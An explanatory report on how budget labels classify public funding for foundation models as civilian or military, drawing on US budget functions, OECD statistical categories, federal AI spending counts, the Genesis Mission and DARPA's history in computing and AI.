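# How meaningful is the line between civilian and military public funding for foundation models?

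## What do "civilian" and "military" mean in a research budget?

Governments label their research and development (R&D) budgets and programmes by category, and one of the main distinctions is between civilian and military work. The Department of Defense accounts for half of US federal R&D, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The label can affect funding decisions. A professor may refuse a defence grant but accept a science agency's money for the same project. A legislature may reserve a fund for civilian work, as the European Union has done, on the assumption that civilian and military money lead to different results.

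Foundation models make that assumption harder to hold. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The work has two phases, pretraining and adaptation. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast collection of text, code or images and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts well what comes next. The developer doesn't need a particular use in mind at this point. During adaptation, someone trains the model further on a smaller, specialised set of data (fine-tuning), connects it to an organisation's own documents and tools, or writes it detailed instructions. People can adapt the same pretrained model to summarise patient notes in a hospital or to sort reports for an army unit choosing targets, so whoever funded the pretraining helped fund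 both uses.

### How an account gets its label

US officials group federal spending by budget function, meaning its public purpose, whichever agency spends the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2017) on the subject explains the system, which has twenty functions, including health (550), energy (270) and general science, space and technology (250). National defence is function 050, which has three parts: the military work of the Department of Defense (051), the defence side of atomic energy (053), and defence-related activities elsewhere (054).

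The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget, assigns the codes. Under the instructions in OMB's *The Budget Data System* (2025), it normally gives one code to each account, a pot of money for an agency or programme that can pay for many projects. In rare cases, it splits an account between functions. OMB staff review the classification each year with the Congressional Budget Office and the staff of the relevant committees. Because OMB classifies accounts rather than individual grants, it does not decide whether a particular grant for a language model is military.

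The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) uses the same codes when it counts federal R&D. It assigns each activity to one function, even when the work serves several. It counts all R&D sponsored by the Department of Defense as national defence, except the work of the Army Corps of Engineers, even when the research also has a health or space objective. The functions are meant to classify spending by purpose, but they classify the Pentagon's research almost entirely by who funds it.

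No budget function is called "civilian". Budget tables use "nondefence" for everything outside function 050, including spending that many people would call military, such as veterans' benefits.

The Department of Energy is a civilian department, but most of its money is for defence because of its work on nuclear weapons. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) gives its request for fiscal year 2027 as $53.91 billion, of which $41.38 billion falls under function 050. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, maintains the US warhead stockpile and provides reactors and fuel to the navy. Congress authorises the agency's spending in the annual defence bill but provides the money in the energy and water bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).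 Most of the department's other defence money goes on cleaning up sites that the weapons programme contaminated.

Conversely, the same energy and water bill funds the civil works of the Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

The Department of Energy also requested $1.2 billion to support AI supercomputers at two of its laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. Its stated reasons include economic strength, technological leadership and national security. The programme behind the request, the Genesis Mission, is to draw on all 17 national laboratories, three of which work on the design of nuclear weapons. Yet the money counts as science. The department's total for function 250 equals the sum of its lines for science, fusion, and AI and quantum research, so anyone going by the label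 would classify the supercomputers as civilian.

### Sorting research by its stated objective

Budget functions are an American arrangement. To compare countries, statisticians use a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard handbook for R&D statistics, tells them to find the items in a government's budget that pay for R&D and sort them by socioeconomic objective, meaning the government's stated aim for the spending.

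The list of objectives, known as NABS, comes from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Defence is the last of the list's fourteen chapters. Eurostat's *Comparison between NABS 2007 and NABS 1992* (2008) includes in that chapter research with a military purpose, along with any basic, nuclear or space research that a defence ministry finances. Research that a defence ministry finances in health, meteorology or telecommunications goes in the civilian chapter for that subject. A cancer study that the Pentagon funds is therefore defence research in the US budget but health research under Eurostat's rule. Countries may not apply the rule evenly, and the OECD keeps a database of national differences in method.

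The scheme is less purely about objectives than its name suggests, because the classification of basic research depends on who funds it. NABS has no chapter for AI, so a science ministry's grant to a university for fundamental work on language models would most naturally go under "general advancement of knowledge", which has a heading that covers computer science. If a defence ministry funds the same project as basic research, even with the same data, code and published model, it goes under defence.

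### Payer, purpose, performer and user

The label "civilian" or "military" might refer to any of four facts about a piece of research: its payer (whose budget the money comes from), its purpose (the aim the funder wrote down), its performer (the organisation that does the work), or its user (whoever ends up using the result). In everyday speech, "military research" can mean all four at once, and for a nuclear warhead all four are military.

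The funder, purpose, performer and eventual user of a research project can be a mix of civilian and military. For example, a defence ministry might pay a university to fine-tune a foundation model to read chest scans, with the stated aim of improving patient care. The university publishes the model for anyone to download, and a foreign army retrains it to identify vehicles in drone footage. The US budget would record the project as defence, Eurostat's scheme would probably record it as health, and neither would record the foreign army's use of the model.

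Official statistics cover the four facts unevenly. Budgets show the payer and, roughly, the purpose. But governments often give money to an agency that passes it on to others, and the OECD warns that a general budget may then lack the detail to identify where the funds end up. To identify the performer, statisticians survey the firms, institutes and universities that do the work. These surveys give more accurate spending totals than budgets, but they appear later, and the people who fill them in cannot always connect the money to a policy aim. Neither source records who runs the resulting model five years later.

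Who performs the research is the weakest of the four guides to whether it is military. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the effects of large changes in US research appropriations since the Second World War. Most of the extra work went to private businesses, universities and public-private research centres rather than to the government's own laboratories, whether the increase was for defence or for other purposes.

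"Dual-use" usually describes research that can be used for both civilian and military purposes. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) cites two stock examples, satellite navigation and the microwave oven, as products of military R&D that found civilian markets. It also lists other meanings of the term, from joint development of a product to the regulation of trade in sensitive goods. In the life sciences, the term often means research that could do harm as well as good, whoever does the harm. Its legal meaning varies with the rule, and export-control law has its own definition.

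Whether software counts as dual-use is disputed. *Creative Uses of IT*, by Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, reports an argument by Lin (2016) that information technology should not count as dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, because it is general-purpose and does no direct harm by itself. The argument has some merit. Enriched uranium has two important uses, and inspectors can recognise both. A foundation model has thousands, and most of them (drafting, translating, searching, writing code) are the same activity in a ministry of health and a ministry of defence. That makes the model's military usefulness more ordinary and harder to separate out, without making it small.

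### Basic research, applied research and development

Labels also don't show what kind of work the money pays for. NCSES sorts this work into three categories. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, without aiming at a particular application. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to produce or improve products and processes. In NCSES's example, studying how plant genomes change can be basic research, but optimising the genome of one crop species cannot.

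The Pentagon uses a finer scale, with eight numbered stages, for its research, development, test and evaluation budget. *DoD 7000.14-R*, the department's financial rulebook, defines the stages. The shares below are calculated from the 2024 figures in NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

| Stage | Name | What the money pays for | Share, 2024 |
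|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals, with no specific product or process in mind | 1.8% |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Possible solutions to broad military needs, short of building a system | 5.1% |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for experiments and simulated tests | 7.6% |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | 26.8% |
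| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering and manufacturing work before full production | 17.7% |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, studies | 6.3% |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in the field or cleared for production | 34.1% |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Developing, buying and maintaining software | 0.6% |

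The numbers mostly mark successive stages, but 6.6 is overhead and 6.8 covers software at any point in its life. The Pentagon calls the first three stages its science and technology budget. At the earliest stage, military research looks much like civilian research. The rulebook's definition of basic research differs from the NCSES definition mainly by limiting the work to fields "related to long-term national security needs", and computer science easily qualifies.

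Foundation models are hard to place on either scale. Pretraining resembles basic research because nobody has fixed the application, and development because it ends in a working product. Programmes in 6.8, the software stage, may buy commercial products off the shelf, which could include a subscription to a company's AI model. The section *Definitions* in the US defence procurement rules equates "research and development" with the work that the eight stages describe, so a contracting officer could count that purchase as R&D. NCSES statisticians would not, because the agency has left 6.7 and 6.8 out of its R&D totals since OMB narrowed the definition of development in 2016. Together the two stages make up about a third of the Pentagon's research budget.

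The distinction between early and late work matters for almost any comparison of military with civilian money. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefence appropriations led to relatively larger rises in basic research, while increases in defence appropriations went mostly into development and product improvement, with businesses doing more of the work. If military research appears to produce less public knowledge, the reason may be that late-stage engineering produces less, whoever pays for it. A fair test of the label would compare work at the same stage, such as a defence agency's basic research with a science agency's.

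Such a comparison is possible in computing, because basic research, the small category at the top of the table, plays a large role there. Nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money went to universities in fiscal year 2022, and the department supplied 46% of federal funds for university R&D in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

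Riebe and colleagues observe that a technology's potential for harm is hard to assess during basic research and becomes easier to assess as the technology matures. OMB assigns its label when the account opens, which for a general model is when its eventual use is hardest to predict.

The label could still be informative about a model. Military-funded models might have capabilities that civilian-funded models lack, armies might be more likely to use them, their makers might work under different rules on publishing, exporting and selling, and they might be more dangerous to their users or others. The label may well predict some of these differences and not others, but a government that relies on it to manage risk needs it to predict danger.

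## How much public money goes into foundation models, and under which label?

The US government publishes no total for its spending on foundation models. Researchers count contracts and grants involving AI of any kind, from medical image analysis to drone navigation, and budget officials publish figures for particular programmes. The defence share of federal AI money is 12% or 99%, depending on the count.

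### Two counts of federal AI money

The 99% comes from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), a study of federal AI contracts. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by the same authors (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), puts the potential value of those contracts at $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion in 2024, with 98.9% of it at the Department of Defense. Potential value is what the contracts would be worth if agencies ordered everything the terms allow. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential value.

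Defence's share of the number of contracts, 1,319 out of 1,743, is smaller than its share of their potential value because its contracts have much higher ceilings. The Department of Commerce had $197 million in AI contracts, the Department of Health and Human Services $138 million and NASA $45 million, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

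The 12% includes grants and is calculated from figures in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute HAI. In 2024, federal agencies committed $5.05 billion to AI through grants, $690 million through contracts and $120 million through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules. The Pentagon accounted for 74% of the contracts and other transaction agreements but only 2% of the grants. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds university research, together gave out 79% of the grant money.

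| Source | What it counts | Total | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | Potential value of AI contracts, 2026 | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |
| Stanford HAI | AI contracts and other transaction agreements, 2024 | $0.81 billion | 74% |
| Stanford HAI | AI grants, 2024 | $5.05 billion | 2% |
| Stanford HAI | All three combined, 2024 | $5.86 billion | 12% (calculated) |

The two studies nearly agree where they measure the same thing: for 2024, Stanford HAI counts $690 million in contracts, and Dawson and colleagues count $675 million in obligated money. Their headline figures differ because one study includes grants, the other counts contract ceilings, and contract spending grew about tenfold between 2024 and 2026.

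If defence holds the same 99% share of obligated contract money as it does of potential contract value, and grants have stayed near their 2024 level, defence would provide roughly 59% of federal AI money in 2026. If civilian grants have shrunk since 2024, its share is higher.

Both studies probably miss some spending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. AI included as a feature of another product may never appear in a contract's description.

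These two studies also don't separate out foundation models. The largest vendors by contract value include Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which mostly build systems or advise agencies rather than pretrain large models. Most of this contract money therefore pays for adapting and using AI, though it might include the price of access to another developer's model.

### The request for fiscal 2027

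The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would greatly increase defence spending on AI. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request listed $13.4 billion under autonomy, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. For 2027, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, lists $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure".

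The money would buy government-owned computing clusters, some capacity owned and run by contractors, regional computing centres in the US and abroad, and container-sized units for field use. The regional centres are meant to support a "strategic training core", which suggests the department expects to train models as well as run them. The department also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects in areas such as intelligence reporting, cyber operations and maintenance.

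News reports give different totals for the same request. Defence Blog, a military news site, reported $4.2 billion for the infrastructure, but that total comes from the procurement document, which covers only one kind of account. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported $58.5 billion, which adds command and control systems to the $46 billion.

The same request would cut the Pentagon's early research. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) put the fall in basic and applied research at $4.5 billion. The article's breakdown is implausible because it shows basic research losing $3.7 billion, when the Pentagon's whole basic research budget would be only about $2.6 billion if it kept its 2024 share. The direction of the change is more reliable, and MeriTalk reported a similar fall in the Army's science and technology budget,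 from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's total request for research, development, test and evaluation rises from $144.9 billion to $210.4 billion, according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 budget maps out plans for federal IT modernization*. Defence money would therefore shift away from early-stage research, where military work most resembles civilian work and where the Pentagon funds much of university computer science.

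Civilian research would also lose money. The Department of Energy's budget would grow by 10%, but nearly all of the increase would go to the nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the cut to the rest of the department at 11%. The department's Office of Science, which funds basic research in the physical sciences, would lose 13%, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The department's request for AI, however, more than doubles.

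### What Congress has done since

Congress had not passed a full defence budget by late November 2026. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was running on a continuing resolution. Such a stopgap law generally holds agencies to the previous year's funding and bars new programmes. The AI infrastructure programme had no money in fiscal 2026, so the Pentagon could not normally start it under a stopgap.

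The $46 billion is also uncertain because the administration requested all of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. After the November midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was "likely off the table". Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for one. He expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion requested, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*.

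The House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defence bill in June on a party-line vote of 34 to 27, according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee's bill is about the same size. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary shows that nearly $69 billion of the Senate bill is money the administration had wanted through reconciliation, including funds for missile defence, F-35 fighters and drones. The committee argued in its explanatory statement that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve its aims. The administration requested $350 billion through reconciliation, about five times what the Senate bill includes, so much of the rest has no obvious route through Congress.

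The House energy and water bill would give the NNSA $27.07 billion, 17% less than requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would give the Department of Energy's nuclear physics programme $79 million more than requested, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The enacted budget may therefore favour defence less than the request does.

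### Who pays for training?

Even the Pentagon's request is small next to private spending. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers who might pay to train foundation models as their demand for chips and electricity grows. Some people argue that governments need to coordinate massive investments to unlock large gains in productivity and well-being, while others think private investors could raise the money.

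Private investors have so far funded foundation models. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, about 14 times what federal agencies awarded for AI in the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) reports that large US cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. The two figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added. Neither measures training alone, since the same data centres also run models for customers.

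The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, come to less than 0.3% of the cloud companies' spending that year. Private companies pay to pretrain the leading models and governments are mostly customers, so a public budget label describes the purchase of a model rather than its creation.

The $46 billion request would change that if Congress funded it. It is more than twice the total of all federal AI awards from 2013 to 2024, and about 15% of the cloud companies' spending in 2025. Bego thinks public money could also enter if investors lose confidence, because governments that treat AI as a strategic asset might come under pressure to support the market.

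### Publicly funded models in Europe

Some European governments do pay for pretraining, at a much smaller scale. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Federal money for these institutions paid for most of the work, and the team trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not prohibit military use.

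OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. In February 2025 it set out to build open models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the European Union's Digital Europe Programme. The US cloud companies spent several thousand times that budget on infrastructure in 2025.

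The Dutch government announced GPT-NL in 2023 with €13.5 million from the economic affairs ministry. Its builders are TNO, an applied research organisation; the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which is part of the justice ministry; and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. GPT-NL has a civilian funder and a civilian purpose, but TNO also does research for the Dutch defence ministry.

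The launch announcements for the three projects named no armed force as a user, but this is weak evidence about who uses the models now, because people who download an open-weight model don't have to report what they do with it. Where European law reserves research money for civilian work, the restriction applies to the funded project, not to people who later download its models.

### The Genesis Mission

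The Genesis Mission is one of the main US programmes that use public money to build foundation models. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, which combines federal scientific datasets with supercomputers and other resources at the national laboratories. The department plans to use the platform to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

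The mission has no single budget line. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts $320 million in awards for developing the platform and a further call for $294 million to fund teams working on scientific challenges. Most of this comes from the department's regular annual budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the department's AI budget by office, including some money for buying commercial AI tools:

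| Office | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | none | none | $1,200 million |
| Office of Science | $274 million | $373 million | $370 million |
| NNSA | $176 million | $283 million | $225 million |
| All others | $319 million | $234 million | $174 million |
| Total | $769 million | $889 million | $1,969 million |

The nuclear weapons agency's share falls from 32% in 2026 to 11% in the 2027 request, mainly because the $1.2 billion for the new office counts as science. By label, the department's AI work is becoming much more civilian, but the department says the mission's investments serve science, energy and national security together.

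Civilian laboratories share the programme with the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The department calls one part, the American Science Cloud, the mission's open platform, but weapons scientists run classified simulations on separate computers, such as El Capitan at Livermore. The NNSA also has its own AI projects for nuclear security, which are entering their second year, and plans to move some of them into early production use. It separately funds research on how AI could help an adversary develop nuclear weapons, and models that detect foreign nuclear weapons work.

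In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Several of them also sell to the Pentagon.

The Genesis Mission gets a different answer on each of the four facts that a label might record:

- **Payer:** Most of the Department of Energy's AI request falls outside the defence budget, but the NNSA's part falls inside it.
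- **Purpose:** The department names both civilian and military aims.
- **Performer:** The work involves civilian laboratories, weapons laboratories and private companies.
- **User:** Scientists in energy, medicine and materials are among the intended users, and so are people who maintain nuclear warheads.

Suppose the Office of Science pays for a model that predicts how metals age, to help engineers design safer power stations. A weapons laboratory could fine-tune it on classified data to predict how warhead components age. The original model would count as science spending in the budget, and the NNSA would pay only for the fine-tuning.

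## What did DARPA's funding of computing and AI lead to?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the Pentagon's agency for long-range, high-risk research. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and called it ARPA until 1972. The agency has funded computing since the early 1960s, so its record is a test of whether military money produces military technology.

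### Licklider's office

In 1961, President Kennedy called for better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. The next year DARPA's director, Jack Ruina, opened the Information Processing Techniques Office and hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. Licklider was mainly interested in how people and computers could think together. Ruina was busy with missile defence and mostly left him alone, according to the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

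One of the office's first large grants went to Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The project worked on time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. Licklider justified the project to the military as command-and-control research, but he wanted a new way of thinking about computing. By 1967, twenty firms were competing to sell time-shared computing to businesses, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe offered time-sharing. Bell Laboratories, a partner in the project, withdrew in 1969, and some of its researchers then wrote Unix, a simpler operating system.

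Civilian money also contributed. MIT had designed the first time-sharing system that Project MAC used under a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

The office also paid for the ARPANET, a network that linked computers at distant sites. It had four nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later. Robert Kahn, a DARPA programme manager, then worked with the computer scientist Vinton Cerf on TCP/IP, the protocols computers use to exchange data on the internet.

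DARPA built up large AI research groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Licklider argued that AI was central to DARPA's mission because advanced command systems would need it. Even so, the National Research Council found that for the first 10 to 15 years, leading figures such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

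DARPA's methods help explain these results. A programme manager with a good idea had to persuade only two people, the head of the office and the head of the agency. Managers funded whole teams for several years and, unlike the NSF, did not have to spread the money around the country. The army, navy and air force did not all share these methods.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction, Section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, was named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Mansfield said that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected to its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that this was the total for relatively basic research, and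 that much of it was related to military needs.

Mansfield then asked Congress's auditors to check how the Pentagon had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* gives the results:

| Organisation | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
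| DARPA | about 400 | 0 |
| Total | about 6,600 | 434 |

Only 220 of the disqualified projects involved money from fiscal 1970. They accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of that year's basic research funds, though many would probably have received more in later years.

The services usually dropped a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because the research was too far from any use. The navy ended 14 years of work on preventing tooth decay through diet, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The air force gave up a study of migrating swans, which it had funded to reduce collisions with aircraft. It disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects on the grounds that such work belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA.

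The Pentagon never defined "direct and apparent", so reviewers disagreed about the same projects. In the navy's general physics programme, the first two levels of review rejected five of 200 projects and the final review rejected 47. An air force team rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official reinstated 73 because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance.

Much of the research continued under a new description. The navy's review form had a category for projects whose title or stated aim failed the test but could pass after rewording. Military officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

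DARPA kept all its projects. Its director said that the agency had already steered them towards defence in 1967 and 1968. GAO doubted some of the decisions to keep projects. It thought the NSF might be a better home for one that would cost nearly $9.6 million and was developing computer tools for behavioural scientists at two universities. In its statement of military relevance, DARPA suggested that the tools could help to find out why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down many aircraft and others none.

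The National Research Council says that the Pentagon transferred several basic research programmes in computer science to the NSF, a civilian agency. GAO noted that the NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 had risen so that the agency could take on good projects that the Pentagon had dropped. These projects became civilian research when the NSF began funding them, though their subject stayed the same.

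Mansfield's amendment was short-lived, but it helped to turn defence research towards shorter-term goals. Licklider's old office had classed all its computing work as basic research, stage 6.1 on the Pentagon's scale. By the early 1970s, more than half of its budget was in stage 6.2, which is closer to use. The AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost little money, but DARPA now wanted interim reports and more tangible results. Other causes were the war, which was squeezing research budgets, and a sceptical 1973 review of AI by the British mathematician James Lighthill, which prompted the Pentagon to examine its own programme.

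### Speech recognition and shared tests

DARPA's first large speech programme failed by the agency's own standards but led to a commercial product. It began in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years and aimed to build a computer that could understand continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, so DARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended the programme without the planned second phase.

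James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, took a statistical approach to speech recognition, using measures such as the probability that particular words follow one another in English. They later worked for IBM and a subsidiary of Exxon, then founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Dragon won several DARPA contracts from 1986 and in 1997 released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group developed statistical models of language with the company's support. Corporate and military money both supported this early work on predicting which words follow others, and developers now pretrain language models on a similar task at a vastly larger scale.

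When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, its managers agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, ran annual evaluations in which groups tried their systems on the same tasks. Groups that were not DARPA contractors also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. Everyone could see which methods worked best, so participants quickly adopted them and put them into products. The National Research Council adds that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, since groups had less reason to pursue methods that scored badly at first.

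DARPA-funded technology served both soldiers and civilians. The brokerage Charles Schwab used it to give share prices over the telephone. DARPA also funded work on translation, and it supplied devices for use in Bosnia that turned spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA's most direct attempt to turn AI research into military products was the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but later withdrew its support, partly because officials feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, but they found many documents in former employees' attics and basements.

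Robert Kahn, by then head of the computing office, wanted to fund better chips, new kinds of computer and AI software, and let the results show what was possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for specific products. The plan they sold combined the two ideas. They promised machines that could see, hear, speak and reason, and three military demonstrators: the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the army, the Pilot's Associate for the air force and a battle management system for the navy.

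The defence contractor Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, which in November 1987 drove itself along a road at an average of 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day, DARPA officials and university researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon argued that the schedule of demonstrations had forced the company to use existing techniques when it should have been using the programme's new research. DARPA stopped developing the vehicle and eventually cancelled the project. Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile fitted out a Chevrolet van to carry computers and graduate students for riskier experiments. Its Navlab project was still running in 2002.

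DARPA cancelled the Pilot's Associate too, after it had produced some useful components. The navy's system did better, giving the service two working expert systems for planning and analysis. Expert systems are programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge.

DART, a later logistics program, helped the US military plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. A former head of DARPA reportedly said that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. The remark is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in defending the agency's spending, so it is weak evidence of DART's value.

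Researchers did not achieve the larger goal of machine intelligence. They could not build an expert system that worked across subjects, and computer vision fell short of what the land vehicle needed. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the plan's goals and went into military and commercial use.

The programme also helped to show that parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, could work in practice. DARPA bought many of them from Thinking Machines, which filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and supported Intel's development of others. In the late 1980s, DARPA's managers dropped machine intelligence as their aim and began to promote fast computers for scientific problems such as weather prediction, so the most prominent product of a military AI programme became a tool for general science.

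DARPA budgeted its Strategic Computing programme as applied research. Applied research made up 58% of federal AI funding in 1984 with the programme included, and 22% without it. The National Research Council calls such categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

### Same label, different rules

The Pentagon ran two chip programmes at about the same time. Both counted as military funding, but their rules differed. DARPA's Very Large Scale Integrated Circuit programme, which began in 1978, funded work with only indirect military uses, allowed researchers to publish and avoided classifying their results. The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, run elsewhere in the Pentagon, required direct relevance to defence and restricted some publication.

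DARPA's open programme produced several commercial technologies. Computer scientists at Berkeley and Stanford designed processors with a simplified instruction set, and Sun Microsystems and MIPS Computer Systems brought the designs to market. DARPA also gave universities money to buy workstations, and those purchases made up 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. A service called MOSIS let university researchers submit a chip design over the ARPANET and receive finished chips in four to ten weeks.

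This suggests that who benefits from research depends more on publication rules than on which department funds it. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two programmes also differed in who took part and how ambitious their aims were.

Roland and Shiman conclude that in practice DARPA cared little about the distinction between civilian and military technology, and justified its work in strictly military terms when Congress or the armed services required it. Politics limited how far it could go in supporting commercial firms. Craig Fields, who became director in 1989, used money from a DARPA programme on high-definition displays to support an American firm that was courting Japanese investors. Competitors complained, the White House objected to government picking commercial winners, and Fields lost his job in April 1990.

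### Would it have happened anyway?

Time-sharing and the internet are famous because they succeeded. Roland and Shiman say that DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress, and they suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. A history that covers only the successes therefore makes military funding look more productive than it was, for both civilians and the military.

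People also misremember who paid for early AI research. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a think tank article, argues for more non-defence research money. It cites the first AI program, written in the 1950s, as an example of investment by agencies like the NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Many people regard the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, as the first successful AI program, and the National Research Council records that the air force paid for almost all of it through RAND.

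Even an accurate record of who paid does not show additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the money. Other funders were active from the start. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched AI as a field, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped to organise it. IBM did pioneering work on simplified-instruction processors before DARPA funded the university designs. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the history of Strategic Computing, computer scientist Jonathan Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending heavily on AI.

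Companies had reasons to hold back, though. IBM was slow to sell its new processors because it feared hurting its mainframe business, and it would not modify its machines for Project MAC. An internal IBM report from about 1960 opposed broad support for AI. Federal agencies supplied the vast majority of university funding for computing research, so companies would have had to change their habits a great deal to replace it.

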